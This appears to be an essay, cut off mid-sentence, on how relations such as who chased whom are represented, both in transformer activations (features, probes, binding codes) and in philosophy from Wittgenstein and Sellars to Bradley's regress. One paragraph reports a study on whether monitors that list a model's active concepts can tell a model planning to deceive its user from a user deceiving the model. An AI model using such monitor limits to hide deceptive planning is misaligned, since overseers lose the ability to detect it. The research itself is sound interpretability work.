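# Whether relations between concepts are carried by relations among representations or by individual features

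## What are the possible ways of representing a relation?

"The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" use the same words but mean different things. A person who understands both sentences, or a machine that answers questions about them correctly, must therefore represent something beyond the three concepts of a dog, a cat and chasing. Philosophers have argued about what that is since at least the end of the nineteenth century. The question has come back in research on neural networks, the kind of system behind present-day language models, because researchers can inspect and alter the numbers inside a network while it processes a sentence and see how its answers change.

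There are four common answers to how a system represents that a dog chased a cat. It may have a separate sign for the relation, as English has the word "chased". It may have one feature for the dog as chaser and a different one for the dog as chased. It may show who chased whom through a relation between its representations of the dog and the cat, as when one word comes before another on a page. Or who chased whom may be determined by the process that reads the representations, rather than by the representations themselves.

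### Vehicles, contents and roles

Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, distinguishes the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*. The vehicle is the physical state or structure that represents something. The content is what the vehicle represents, and it determines the conditions under which the representation is accurate. Her example is an adding machine. Certain physical states of the machine serve as numerals, and the machine is built so that the states for two numbers cause the state for their sum. The numerals are vehicles, the numbers are contents, and the causal relations hold only among the vehicles. Similarly, the written word "dog" is a vehicle and the animal is its content.

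Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warns against reading the properties of vehicles into their contents, or the reverse. In "The dog chased the cat", the word "dog" is to the left of the word "cat", but this doesn't imply that the dog was to the left of the cat. An English reader uses the word order to work out which animal did the chasing. Each of the four answers similarly uses some fact about vehicles to represent who did the chasing, and that fact need not resemble chasing.

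A relation holds between things, whereas a property holds of one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) sorts two-place relations by what happens when the two things swap places. Being married to is *symmetric* because if x is married to y, then y is married to x. Loving and chasing are *non-symmetric* because x can love or chase y without the reverse being true. A bare collection of concepts is nearly enough to represent a symmetric relation, since "dog, cat, next to" describes the same situation whichever animal comes first. But "dog, cat, chase" could mean that the dog chases the cat or that the cat chases the dog, and a collection for a three-place relation, such as giving, can have six readings.

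One way to describe the difference is that chasing has two positions, or *roles*, the chaser and the one who flees, and different items, or *fillers*, occupy them in the two sentences. Another is to write the ordered pairs ⟨dog, cat⟩ and ⟨cat, dog⟩. That notation is handy but explains little because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a sequence already presupposes the difference between coming first and coming second. If a network represents an ordered pair, we still have to explain what in the network marks which member is first.

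### What there is to look at in a neural network

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an *activation vector*, for every token. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the input "Dogs jump.", for which a model typically produces three vectors per layer, one each for "Dogs", "jump" and the full stop. Each layer reads from and adds to a running vector at each position, called the *residual stream*.

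Information passes between positions by *attention*. The model computes a "query" from one token's vector and a "key" from another's, and the fit between them determines how much information flows from the second token to the first. In most language models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in "The dog chased the cat", the vector for "cat" can include information about the dog, but not vice versa. These vectors exist only while the model processes the text. The model's *weights* persist from one text to the next. They are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model computes one vector from another.

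The linear representation hypothesis, a common working assumption, is that each concept has its own direction in activation space. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write an activation vector as a weighted sum, x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, in which each v is the direction of one *feature* and each a is that feature's strength. If few features are active at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of x with a feature's direction approximately recovers that feature's strength. Because the directions need not be exactly perpendicular, a space can hold more features than it has dimensions.

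Two tools are based on this picture. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect a property, such as whether the dog is the one chasing. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a long list of directions without labels and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to interpret the directions.

A plain sum of concept vectors cannot distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", because the order of addition doesn't change the result. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], so their sum is [2.6, 1.5] whichever comes first. Including a vector for chasing doesn't help, since it would be in both sums.

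### The four carriers

To represent who chased whom, a system must contain something that varies with who chased whom, and its behaviour must depend on that variation. The second requirement is harder to establish. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), built it into their definition of a "classical" system, one that computes over structured symbols. In such a system, the physical properties that encode the symbols' structure also cause the behaviour. Structure that an observer can find but that nothing in the system depends on does not count. A successful probe of a network is therefore evidence only for the first requirement. Testing the second means changing the supposed carrier and checking whether the model now answers as if the cat had done the chasing.

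A **relation sign** is a separate vehicle that stands for the relation, such as the word "chased" or a vector for "capital of". "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" both contain "chased", so that word can't distinguish them. A system could distinguish them by using two signs, "chased" and "was chased by", and keeping "dog" before "cat" in both cases. But it would still need the fixed order, because "dog", "cat" and "was chased by" in no particular order don't show which animal chased the other. A relation sign can specify *which* relation holds, such as chasing rather than feeding, and it can reverse the direction of a relation once something else distinguishes the two items.

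A network represents chasing with its own vector if the same vector is present when a dog chases a cat and when a doctor chases a lawyer, and can be separated from the vectors for the participants. Replacing it with the vector for feeding should change the represented event from chasing to feeding without changing the participants. If the vector also encodes direction, replacing it with the vector for the converse relation, "is chased by", should swap the chaser and the chased.

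A **conjunctive feature** represents a concept and its role together. "The dog chases the cat" activates "dog as chaser" and "cat as chased", while "the cat chases the dog" activates "cat as chaser" and "dog as chased", so adding up the features gives a different result for each sentence.

Representing relations with individual features can require a very large number of features. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses test sentences built from 77 occupations and five verbs. One feature for each noun in each of its two roles, plus one for each verb, makes 159 features, which is manageable. But when one vector has to represent two events, these features don't show which nouns belong to the same event. "The dog chased the cat and the horse chased the mouse" activates the same features as "the dog chased the mouse and the horse chased the cat."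 A feature for each complete event avoids this confusion, but with two different people in each event, even this small vocabulary requires 77 × 76 × 5 = 29,260 features. Real languages have vastly more words and grammatical slots, and Zhang and McCoy think that even one feature for each word in each slot would be hopelessly many.

The number of features required may not be a decisive objection, since a large space can hold many directions. A stronger objection is that a network that learns a separate feature for each combination has no feature for a combination it hasn't seen. McCoy and colleagues tested a related point. They fitted a model of a network's vectors while withholding certain pairings, such as every sentence with "scientist" as the subject, and then checked whether the model predicted the vectors for those pairings. It could do so only if the network built "scientist as subject"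 by a general rule from parts it also used elsewhere. The model did predict the withheld vectors. So a network may well have a direction for "dog as chaser" that is not a conjunctive feature in the strict sense, because the network composes it from a filler and a role. Tensor products are the best-known scheme for doing this.

The strict answer is true if a feature responds when the dog chases, but not when the dog is chased or when the cat chases. Suppressing this feature should specifically impair how the network processes dogs as chasers, and the features for other chasers should not systematically resemble it.

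A relation can be represented by **a relation among representations**. The two sentences consist of the same written words in a different arrangement, and the word "dog" alone doesn't show whether the dog chased or fled. The arrangement involves more than which noun comes first, since "The cat was chased by the dog" reverses the nouns but the dog is still the chaser.

A network might represent a relation as a distance or direction between two vectors, or as attention from one position to another. Wattenberg and Viégas describe two other possibilities from software engineering. One token's vector may contain a pointer, which records another token's position. Or two tokens may share an identifier, in which case the system treats them as belonging together because their vectors nearly match within a small part of the space, whatever the matching values are. An investigator may have to examine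 vectors in pairs to find such relations, because neither vector reveals the relation by itself.

A causal link between two representations is not enough to represent a relation between the things they stand for. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The connection lets one state cause another, but it does not make "A" a part of "A&B". Likewise, a connection from a dog node to a cat node would let the first activate the second, but it would not represent a dog chasing a cat.

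This answer is true if neither vector alone determines who chased whom, but the two together do. Shifting one vector relative to the other should then change the model's answer, while shifting both in a way that preserves their relation should not. In a transformer, attention copies information between positions, so a relation between two vectors at one layer can be encoded in a single vector at the next. How the relation is represented may therefore differ from layer to layer.

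One possible way to represent a relation is through **an operation in the reader**, which may be a person or a later layer of the network. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, discusses the rings in a tree trunk, which match the tree's age although nothing in the tree reads them. On one influential view, a representation needs a consumer that uses it, and that use helps fix its content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) extends this idea to machine learning, where what a representation does depends partly on the downstream subsystems that use it.

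The meaning of a sentence depends partly on its reader. Someone who followed the convention that the fleeing animal comes first would take "dog chased cat" to mean that the cat did the chasing. In its modest form, this answer supplements the other three, since an arrangement or a sign has its meaning only for a system that treats it in a certain way.

The bolder form uses none of the other three. The network has vectors for the items but nothing that stands for the relation, which lies in what the network does to those vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas mention a scheme that would fit. If y is the vector for one thing, the vector for the related thing is roughly Ay + b, where the matrix A and the vector b depend only on the relation. A network might get from "France" to "Paris" by applying such an operation, stored in its weights. The bolder form is true if changing the operation, without changing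 the items' vectors, changes which things the network treats as related, and if a search of the vectors finds nothing else that carries the relation.

### Lasting and contextual relations

The bold form of the reader answer fails for the dog and the cat. A model's weights ordinarily stay the same from one sentence to the other, so if its activations were also identical, it would give the same answers about both. The activations must therefore already differ somewhere for the reader to produce different answers.

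Paris being the capital of France is a *lasting relation*, which the model learned in training and brings to every text. The chase is a *contextual relation*, which the model has to pick up from the text at hand and which may hold nowhere else. Lasting relations can be stored in the weights, so an operation could plausibly represent them. Conjunctive features are also more practical for lasting relations, because a famous fact recurs in the training text often enough to get its own feature, whereas a story can describe any one thing chasing any other. The two kinds of relation can conflict, as when a model reads a novel in which Lyon is the capital of France and has to follow the novel without losing the fact that the real capital is Paris.

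Lasting relations may also shape how a model arranges concepts relative to one another. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, found that a model arranges its vectors for words such as "icy water" and "boiling water" in partly the same way as its vectors for the matching temperatures. Yet "boiling water" and 100 °C shared none of their twenty most active sparse-autoencoder features.

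For a contextual relation, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used texts in which, for example, a table comes from a factory in Australia and a brush from a designer in France. The activations at "France" encoded something like "second object, second relation", and shifting those two indices pushed the model towards a different answer. This code is conjunctive because it combines an object with a relation. But it identifies each by its position in a running list, so the same code could represent a brush in one text and a violin in another.

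Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, study the difference between a model planning to deceive the user and the user planning to deceive the model. Anyone who monitors a model by listing its active concepts would get the same list for both. In their experiments, on sentences such as one in which a doctor treats someone, linear probes recovered who had which role almost perfectly from the residual stream, so the information is present there. But a probe could succeed equally well on separately learned conjunctive features or on vectors that the model composes by rule, so its accuracy alone does not show which of these the model uses.

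## Can two names say that things are related without a word for the relation?

A sentence with a relation sign such as "chased" also needs word order, or something equivalent, to show who chased whom. It is less obvious whether a language could do without the relation sign. The early work of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein suggests that it could, and the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars later imagined a language with no relation words.

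### A sentence as a fact about names

In *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Wittgenstein writes "aRb" for a sentence stating that one thing, a, stands in a relation R to another thing, b. In remark 3.1432, he holds that a fact about the two names expresses this fact about the two things: "That 'a' stands in a certain relation to 'b' says that aRb." He rejects the seemingly natural description that the string of three letters expresses it.

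If someone cuts the words "dog", "chased" and "cat" out of a newspaper and drops them into an envelope, the contents are neither true nor false. The words make a claim only once someone lays them out in a row. Wittgenstein's example uses tables, chairs and books instead of written signs, and their positions relative to one another express the sense of the sentence. He thinks print hides the role of arrangement because a printed sentence looks much like a word.

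The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1923), reviewing the book, distinguished two parts of this theory. A picture is the fact that its elements are combined in a definite way, and its elements are also correlated with objects. Understanding a sentence therefore requires knowing both what each name stands for and what their combination means.

False sentences give another reason to deny that a sentence is a complicated name. If "a is below b" named the fact that a is below b, it would have nothing to name when a was above b. But the sentence is just as meaningful then, and we can understand it without knowing whether it is true. The names are arranged the same way in either case. Wittgenstein concludes that we can describe states of affairs but can't name them.

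### What the letter "R" does

The string "aRb" contains an "R", so the theory has to explain what that letter is for. Wittgenstein had given an answer in 1914, in *Notes Dictated to G.E. Moore in Norway*. He said that the symbol is the fact that "R" stands between one name and another, not the letter "R" itself. The "certain relation" of 3.1432 would then be the relation that "a" has to "b" when "a" is on the left of an "R" and "b" is on its right.

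The same notes compare "Plato Socrates" with "Abracadabra Socrates". "Plato Socrates" has no meaning, because no convention gives a meaning to the fact that "Plato" is to the left of a name. It looks as if it might mean something because we know that "Plato" has a meaning.

The German logician Gottlob Frege had a different explanation of why a sentence is more than a list. In "On Concept and Object" (1892), he argued that a concept word such as "is a horse" has a gap and stands for a concept, which is incomplete in a corresponding way. A relation word has two gaps. In his view, the parts of a thought hold together because at least one of them is incomplete. This led him to the awkward conclusion that the phrase "the concept *horse*" must stand for a complete object rather than a concept, because the phrase has no gap.

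For Frege, then, "chased" stands for something, although no name could stand for the same thing. In Wittgenstein's 1914 notes, however, the letter "R" alone doesn't stand for anything. Names stand for things, and relations between the signs correspond to relations between the things. Frege also regarded a whole sentence as a kind of compound name, which Wittgenstein thought was possible only because of how sentences look in print.

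### Sellars and the language without relation words

Sellars developed 3.1432 into an argument about relation words in "Naming and Saying" (1962). He begins with the sentence "aRb", which appears to have three parts. He argues that if the sentence is a fact about names, that fact involves only two names. It is the fact that "a" and "b" stand in a certain relation, and it represents the fact that a and b stand in a certain relation.

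The letter "R" therefore relates the two names by standing between them, and is not itself a third name. Similarly, when one picture hangs from another by a hook, the hook joins them without being a third picture.

If that is all "R" does, then any other way of relating the two names should work as well. Sellars imagines a language, Jumblese, that has names but no predicates. Its speakers relate names directly, for example by writing one above another where we would put a relation word between them. To say that something has a property, they write its name in a distinctive style, as if we wrote "a" in bold type to state that a is red.

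To say that a is below b, a speaker of Jumblese could write "a" under "b". The arrangement of the names needn't resemble the relation. Writing "a" *over* "b" would work equally well if everyone followed that convention, and speakers could write "a" to the left of "b" to say that a loves b, even though loving has no spatial direction.

### Bergmann's third name

The philosopher Gustav Bergmann agreed with Sellars that the arrangement of a sentence shows something that no part of the sentence names, but he disagreed about what it shows. He thought an ideal language would have names for relations as well as for particular things. "Below" would name the relation of being below, so "a is below b" would contain three names. Their arrangement would show only that a and b *exemplify* the relation, meaning that the relation holds between them.

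Exemplification has no name in this scheme. If it had one, the sentence would contain four names and something would still have to connect them, which is how the regress associated with F. H. Bradley begins.

The two schemes differ in what a writer has to change to get from one statement to another:

| Statement | Jumblese | A notation of Bergmann's kind |
|---|---|---|
| a is below b | "a" under "b" | Below a b |
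| b is below a | "b" under "a" | Below b a |
| a loves b | "a" to the left of "b" | Loves a b |

To change the relation from being below to loving, a writer of Jumblese rearranges the two names, while a writer of Bergmann's notation replaces the relation's name. To reverse the relation, both writers swap "a" and "b". So even though Bergmann's notation names the relation, its arrangement must still show which of the two things is lower, as well as that exemplification holds. The disagreement is over whether arrangement also shows *which relation* holds.

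Bergmann's side can reasonably reply that the position of the names in Jumblese may itself be a name for the relation, in an unusual form. A learner has to find out what writing one name under another stands for, just as an English learner has to find out what "below" stands for. But a name is an item that can be put in different arrangements with other items, and the position isn't. We can write "below" by itself, as in a dictionary, but we can't write the Jumblese position without writing at least two other things. Jumblese does have something that corresponds to the relation, but it isn't a third item alongside the names.

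This shows that a language can express relations without naming them. Sellars wanted to show that English relation words are not names, but that doesn't follow, because English could have a name for something that another language expresses without one. He needs the further claim that "below" does the same job in English as position does in Jumblese, and his account of abstract nouns is meant to support it.

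### Whether Wittgenstein meant ordinary sentences

Sellars thought he was defending Wittgenstein's own view, but commentators had already been arguing about 3.1432 for several years. Daitz's *The Picture Theory of Meaning* (1953) attacked the picture theory as an account of how words mean, and Ellis Evans replied in 1955 with a note on 3.1432. Irving Copi's *Objects, Properties, and Relations in the Tractatus* (1958) then objected to an assumption that Daitz and Evans shared. According to Evans's reply, *About "aRb"* (1959), they had both assumed that 3.1432 gives the proper analysis of ordinary sentences of the form "aRb". Bertrand Russell had assumed the same in his introduction to the *Tractatus*. Copi questioned the assumption because he held that the book isn't about ordinary language at all.

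If Copi is right, 3.1432 is about completely analysed sentences, which might contain no relation words, so it has little bearing on the word "chased". Some passages fit his reading. The *Tractatus* holds that every proposition has exactly one complete analysis and that everyday language disguises thought. It also requires a proposition to have exactly as many distinguishable parts as the situation it represents. Two names in Jumblese would meet this requirement for a situation of two objects, but "aRb" appears to have one part too many.

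But the notes dictated to Moore count against restricting the point to sentences without relation words. In them, Wittgenstein applies it to a string that contains an "R". He adds that a, R and b are not simple, so the proposition can be analysed further, but he expects the final analysis to still yield propositions in which one thing is between two others. At least in 1914, he didn't think the relation sign had to disappear before a fact about the names could express anything.

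A related dispute concerns what Wittgenstein's "objects" are. Copi and Elizabeth Anscombe, who was Wittgenstein's student and later his translator, take them all to be particular things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Logical Atomism* supports this reading by citing Wittgenstein's remark that material properties are first formed by the configuration of objects, and notes that interpreters have also used 3.1432 to support it. Sellars needs this reading because it leaves no object for a relation word to name.

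Erik Stenius, Merrill Hintikka and Jaakko Hintikka defended the opposite reading, on which Wittgenstein's names include relational expressions. In support of this reading, a notebook entry from 1915 counts properties and relations as objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that in 1930–31 Wittgenstein told Desmond Lee, who attended his Cambridge lectures, that "a proposition is not two things connected by a relation", which is hard to reconcile with Sellars's two-name analysis. But the first statement predates the Tractatus and the second came about a decade after it, so neither proves what he meant in the book. The case for Jumblese doesn't depend on which reading is right, because a language can be possible whether or not Wittgenstein had it in mind.

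### Conventions, quantifiers and names for relations

Two written names stand in many relations to each other. One may be under the other, and also smaller, further left, in darker ink and written a minute later. Nothing in the marks determines which of these relations expresses anything. Wittgenstein recognised this. He told Moore that we can compare the lengths of two lines without any convention, but can compare a proposition with reality only because conventions have given its names and relations their meanings. In the *Tractatus* he compares language to a musical score and a gramophone record, which look nothing like each other. They have in common a rule that lets a musician get the symphony from the score, and another for getting the score back from the groove.

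Theories of structural representation hold that a match between the patterns of signs and things can partly replace convention in determining what the signs represent. Jumblese, however, needs no such match beyond having a distinct arrangement for each relation.

A speaker of Jumblese can follow the convention without having stated it in any language. We need a relation word such as "below" to state it in English, as in "put 'a' under 'b' when a is below b", but the speaker doesn't need one to follow the practice. In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Sellars argued that people couldn't learn a first language if doing so meant obeying rules that they already had to understand in some other language. Training can give learners a pattern of behaviour that exists because of a rule their teachers know, without the learners representing the rule.

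Quantifying over relations is harder in Jumblese. English speakers can say that a is related to b in some way without specifying how. In logical notation, we do this by replacing the "R" in "aRb" with a variable and writing (∃R) aRb, "there is some R such that a has R to b", but Jumblese has no letter to replace.

In Jumblese, the arrangement of the names expresses the relation, so a variable for relations would have to be an arrangement too. Speakers could reserve one arrangement, say diagonal, for the claim that two things are related *somehow*, and allow anyone who had written "a" under "b" to infer the diagonal version. They would need further devices for more complicated claims, such as that a is related to b in the same way as c is to d. These might be clumsy, but nothing seems to rule them out.

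A defender of Bergmann could object that any such claim still assumes there are relations for the variable to range over, whatever shape the variable takes. Sellars had rejected this way of understanding quantifiers in "Grammar and Existence" (1960). From "a is red" we can infer "a is something", where "something" replaces an adjective rather than introducing an object called redness. "a is somehow related to b" would similarly generalise over ways of being related without treating them as objects. Whether quantifiers can work like this is a large dispute that Jumblese alone can't resolve.

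The last difficulty is how to mention a relation without stating that it holds. Some cases are easy. Someone who says "If a is below b, then b is wet" doesn't claim that a is below b. A speaker of Jumblese could put the two arranged names inside a larger sign for "if", because arranging them expresses a possible situation without asserting that it is actual. Wittgenstein makes the same point about sentences in general when he says that a sentence must have a sense before anyone can assert or deny it.

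"Being below is transitive" is harder to express in Jumblese because its subject is the relation itself. We can state part of its meaning without a noun for the relation by saying that whenever x is below y and y is below z, x is below z. Jumblese can express this by putting variables where the names would go. But "Being below is one of the relations that Euclid never mentions" doesn't seem to be a claim about things below other things.

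Sellars answers that nouns such as "belowness" are covertly about language. They pick out a role that expressions can play, and different languages can fill that role differently. English uses the words "is below", and Jumblese uses the placement of one name under another. To say that a and b exemplify belowness is then roughly to say that it is *true* that a is below b. Exemplification would be something like truth, a notion we use to talk about statements, and we would not need Bergmann's tie between objects and relations.

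This part of his position is the easiest to resist. A role that both languages can fill looks like an abstract thing itself, so Sellars may have explained one universal with another. Someone who thinks that objects were below other objects before there were any languages may also doubt that the word "belowness" is about language. Sellars can agree that they were and reply that he denied only that this required an additional thing, belowness. The reply is consistent, but it relies on his theory of abstract nouns, which a reader could reject while accepting everything about how Jumblese is written.

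### How much follows for other systems

Jumblese shows that a language can do without separate relation signs, but also why they are useful. Without them, speakers would need a distinguishable arrangement of names for every relation they wanted to express, and they would soon run out of convenient positions on the page. Relation words make new arrangements easy to create, since two names with "chased" between them are arranged differently from two names with "fed" between them.

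The argument that some arrangement is *necessary* applies only to signs made of parts that can recur in other signs, as when a sentence communicates what the *Tractatus* calls "a new sense with old words". Wittgenstein thought that even the one-word Latin sentence "ambulo", "I walk", has parts, because its stem gives a different sense with another ending. But a household could agree that a red lamp in the window means that the dog has chased the cat, and the lamp contains no names to arrange. Wittgenstein would have denied that the lamp is a picture of the chase, though it would still inform anyone who knew the agreement. A conjunctive feature for a complete event would resemble the lamp.

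Features such as "dog as chaser" and "cat as chased" are a mixed case. They must be active together to represent the chase, and being active together is a relation among representations. But this relation is symmetric, so only the individual features indicate which animal did the chasing. A relation among representations can therefore be necessary to represent an event even though it carries no information about who did what.

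So we can't use 3.1432 to determine how a particular brain or network represents a chase. A system with a vector for chasing could satisfy it, because that vector would still have to be combined with the others in some way. A system that worked like Jumblese could satisfy it too.

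## Does treating the relation as one more item lead to a regress?

Bergmann's scheme has no name for exemplification, so it avoids the first step of a regress that the British idealist F. H. Bradley described in 1893. Bradley thought the regress showed that relations are unreal. Few philosophers now accept that conclusion, but a version of his argument applied to signs is harder to dismiss. It suggests that a system can't represent who chased whom just by adding one more sign.

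### Bradley's dilemma

Bradley, in *Appearance and Reality* (1893), starts from a lump of sugar, which is white, hard and sweet. He doesn't think there is a further thing underneath these qualities, but something has to unite them, and a relation seems the obvious candidate. He then asks how the relation stands to the qualities it is supposed to unite. For a relation R and two terms A and B, the argument runs as follows:

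1. Suppose that R relates A and B, and that R is something distinct from both of them.
2. Either R is nothing to A and B, or it is something to them.
3. If R is nothing to them, it doesn't relate them.
4. If R is something to them, then R must itself stand in a relation to A and B.
5. That further relation, R′, is also distinct from the things it relates, so steps 2 to 4 apply to it too.
6. The series never ends, and no relation in it can relate anything until another one has done so.

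Bradley writes that "the links are united by a link", and that this link has two ends, each of which needs a new link. Hakkarainen and Keinänen, in *Bradley's Reductio of Relations and Formal Ontological Relations*, draw the result as a branching tree. A relation R between A and B needs one relation to join it to A and another to join it to B. Those two need four more, the four need eight, and so on without end.

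In a footnote, Bradley considers treating R as a property of its terms rather than as a separate item. If R were a property of A alone, it wouldn't relate A to anything, and the same problem arises if it is a property of each term separately. If it were a single property that A and B share, nothing would make them two distinct terms. He concludes that thinking with terms and relations is a practical makeshift that gives us appearance rather than truth.

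Step 4 is the weak point. Katarina Perovic objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bradley's Regress* (2017) that Bradley simply assumes a relation distinct from its terms can't relate them. If we drop that assumption, R could relate A and B without R′.

### Facts and sentences

Suppose a dog is chasing a squirrel while a fox chases a cat. The dog, the cat and chasing all exist, but the dog isn't chasing the cat. What more would there be if the dog were chasing the cat? This question is about the animals, and it would arise even if nobody had ever described them.

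A parallel question about signs is what the sentence "Alice is wise" has that the list "wise, Alice, is" lacks. Philosophers call this the problem of the unity of the proposition. Someone who writes the list "dog, chasing, cat", for example, hasn't said that anything happened.

The two questions need different answers. A false sentence is as unified as a true one, even though it states no fact, so whatever unites a fact can't be what unites the sentence that states it. *The Unity of the Fact* (2005) similarly criticizes theories that confuse a proposition with the fact it represents. Eklund (2019), in *Regress, unity, facts, and propositions*, also distinguishes several problems that philosophers have called Bradley's regress.

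### Russell on relations that relate

In *The Principles of Mathematics*, Russell (1903) considers the proposition "A differs from B". Analysis seems to show that its constituents are A, difference and B, but listing these three doesn't reconstruct the proposition. Russell argues that it doesn't help to add that A is the *referent*, the term the relation goes from, and B the *relatum*, the term it goes to, because "A, referent, difference, relatum, B" is "still merely a list of terms".

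Russell concludes that a relation can occur in two ways. The verb "differs" expresses a relation that actually relates A and B, whereas the noun "difference" picks out the relation by itself. The same distinction holds between "chased" and "chasing". He admits that he can't give a clear account of it.

Russell used "proposition" to mean something made up of the things it is about, not of words. His problem therefore doesn't fit neatly under either the question about facts or the question about signs. But his repaired list also fails if we read it as a row of words.

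Later in the book, Russell answers Bradley by distinguishing two kinds of endless series. In the first, a proposition implies a second, which implies a third, and so on, and this is no more troubling than the series of whole numbers. In the second, we can't say what the original proposition *means* without going through the whole series, so we never find out. Russell thinks Bradley's regress is of the first, harmless kind. "a exceeds b" implies that a stands in some relation to exceeding, but that isn't part of what the proposition means. He is less sure about "a is greater than b", because "is" and "than" must mean something, and they may well express how a and b are related to *greater*.

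Speaks (2007), in *Russell's reply to Bradley's regress argument*, thinks the real issue is whether Bradley may demand an analysis of every relational fact in more basic terms. Any such analysis would have to state another relational fact, so if the demand is fair, Bradley's argument succeeds. But someone who already believes that dogs chase cats has little reason to accept the demand.

Bradley and Russell returned to the subject in the journal *Mind* in 1910 and 1911. Russell said that a complex differs from a mere collection because the relation enters the complex as one that relates. *Notes to Bradley's Regress* (Perovic 2025) quotes Russell's complaint that Bradley seems to mean by an external relation "a relation which does not relate". Bradley asked what the difference was between a relation that relates and one that doesn't. Russell had no further answer, since he took the difference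 to be basic.

Explaining what distinguishes a proposition from a list would not explain what distinguishes "A is greater than B" from "B is greater than A". Russell observes that these two propositions have exactly the same constituents, and that the relation relates them in both. They differ in what he called the *sense* of the relation, meaning its direction, which he thought nobody could define. Representing the dog's chase therefore requires both unity and direction, and Bradley's regress is mainly about unity.

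### Replies about relations in the world

The bluntest reply to Bradley is that relations relate their terms without needing anything further to connect them. C. D. Broad wrote in 1933 that Bradley pictured A and B as two objects fastened together with string, where the string needs glue at each end and the glue needs more glue. Reinhardt Grossmann similarly thought that the argument refutes only the assumption that relations must themselves be related to their terms. On this view, chasing is a relation, but a dog's *standing* in that relation to a cat is not a further relation, even though we have a phrase for it.

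The usual objection is that this doesn't explain how relations relate. Fraser MacBride, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relations, agrees that the problem would go away if we could see that bearing a relation isn't another relation, but he thinks we still need to explain why it seems to be one. Russell argued in 1924 that Bradley's argument was more likely to contain a mistake than science as a whole, which describes things as related in space and time. That is a good reason to think Bradley's argument contains a mistake, but it doesn't show where the mistake is.

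Some philosophers have agreed with Bradley that an ordinary relation couldn't join a thing to its properties, and have introduced a special tie instead. Bergmann called his a *nexus*, and P. F. Strawson also proposed non-relational ties. It is hard to see how such a tie differs from a relation except in being exempt from the regress. William Vallicella adds that we could still ask what distinguishes a fact from the mere collection of a thing, a property and a nexus.

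Hakkarainen and Keinänen also avoid the tie. They argue that two things can be related without there being any entity that is the relation. Their main example is two simple natures whose difference consists only in the existence of both. This account works for difference but is harder to apply to chasing, because the same dog and the same cat could exist without any chase. It would need to be supplemented with an account of what makes the chase occur, and reducing relations to properties is one attempt to provide that.

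Another group of replies starts from **facts**. David Armstrong and Kenneth Olson hold that the fact that the dog chases the cat unites the dog, the cat and chasing. For Olson, the connection is the fact itself, not an ingredient of it. Armstrong adds that two different facts can have the same constituents, as they must if the dog's chasing the cat differs from the cat's chasing the dog.

**Relation tropes** are particular instances of relations, such as this dog's chasing of this cat on this occasion. Anna-Sofia Maurin, and separately Jan Willem Wieland and Arianna Betti, suggest that such a trope can't exist without relating the things it relates. Although a general relation of chasing could exist while the dog slept, this particular chasing couldn't, so no further relation is needed to connect it to the dog and the cat.

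MacBride charges both groups with presupposing what they should explain. The fact that the dog chases the cat differs from the three items on their own only because the items are related in the fact. If Bradley has made us doubt that things can be related, he has therefore made us doubt that there are facts. The trope theorist similarly assumes that some items succeed in relating others. MacBride compares this to answering the problem of evil by asserting that God exists. If God exists, the problem must have some solution, but we still don't know what it is.

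This objection seems right against anyone who offers facts or tropes as a *refutation* of Bradley. It is weaker against someone who rejects Bradley's demand for other reasons and wants to know what kinds of thing the world contains. That person can say the world contains facts or tropes without claiming to have shown from scratch that relating is possible.

Frege's concepts are incomplete, with gaps for objects to fill, so a concept and an object might unite without any intermediary. But saying that a concept needs completing only describes what it depends on. It doesn't yet explain how a concept and an object that merely both exist differ from a pair in which one completes the other. Perovic, who has defended a view of this type, accepts leaving that difference unexplained because she thinks properties and their bearers exist only within states of affairs. Relations raise a further difficulty,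 because "… chased …" has two gaps and "dog" fits either. Incompleteness might explain why the filled-in expression isn't a list, but the gaps also need to be distinct, and we need to know which one "dog" fills.

The remaining reply is that the regress is real but harmless. Armstrong compares it to a series of truths. If the dog chases the cat, then it is true that the dog chases the cat, and true that this is true, and so on, but the one chase makes them all true. Francesco Orilia goes further: he allows each fact to be explained by the next, without end, and thinks that we learn something at every step.

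According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, a regress may be objectionable in itself or may only reveal some other defect in a theory. Hakkarainen and Keinänen, following Ricki Bliss, find a defect of the second kind here. At each level, we explain how a relation joins things by citing more relations that join things, so what we set out to explain reappears each time. This counts against Orilia's version but not Armstrong's, in which the chasing already relates the dog and the cat, and the rest of the series adds nothing. But Armstrong then needs a relation that relates things without a further relation, as Broad had already said.

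### What the argument shows about signs

Vallicella thinks that something outside the constituents of a fact has to unite them, and he can conceive of it only as something like God or a transcendental consciousness. That is a large assumption to make to explain a fact as ordinary as a dog's chasing a cat. But with a sentence, a reader outside it does treat its words as joined. The series of signs ends when the reader responds to how the words are arranged instead of looking for another word. Adding the note "the animal named first did the chasing" wouldn't remove the need for such a response, because the reader would still have to know how to apply the note.

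The same is true of a network. Since a plain sum of features for dog, cat and chasing is the same whichever animal does the chasing, a designer might try Russell's repair and add one feature for the role of chaser and another for the role of chased:

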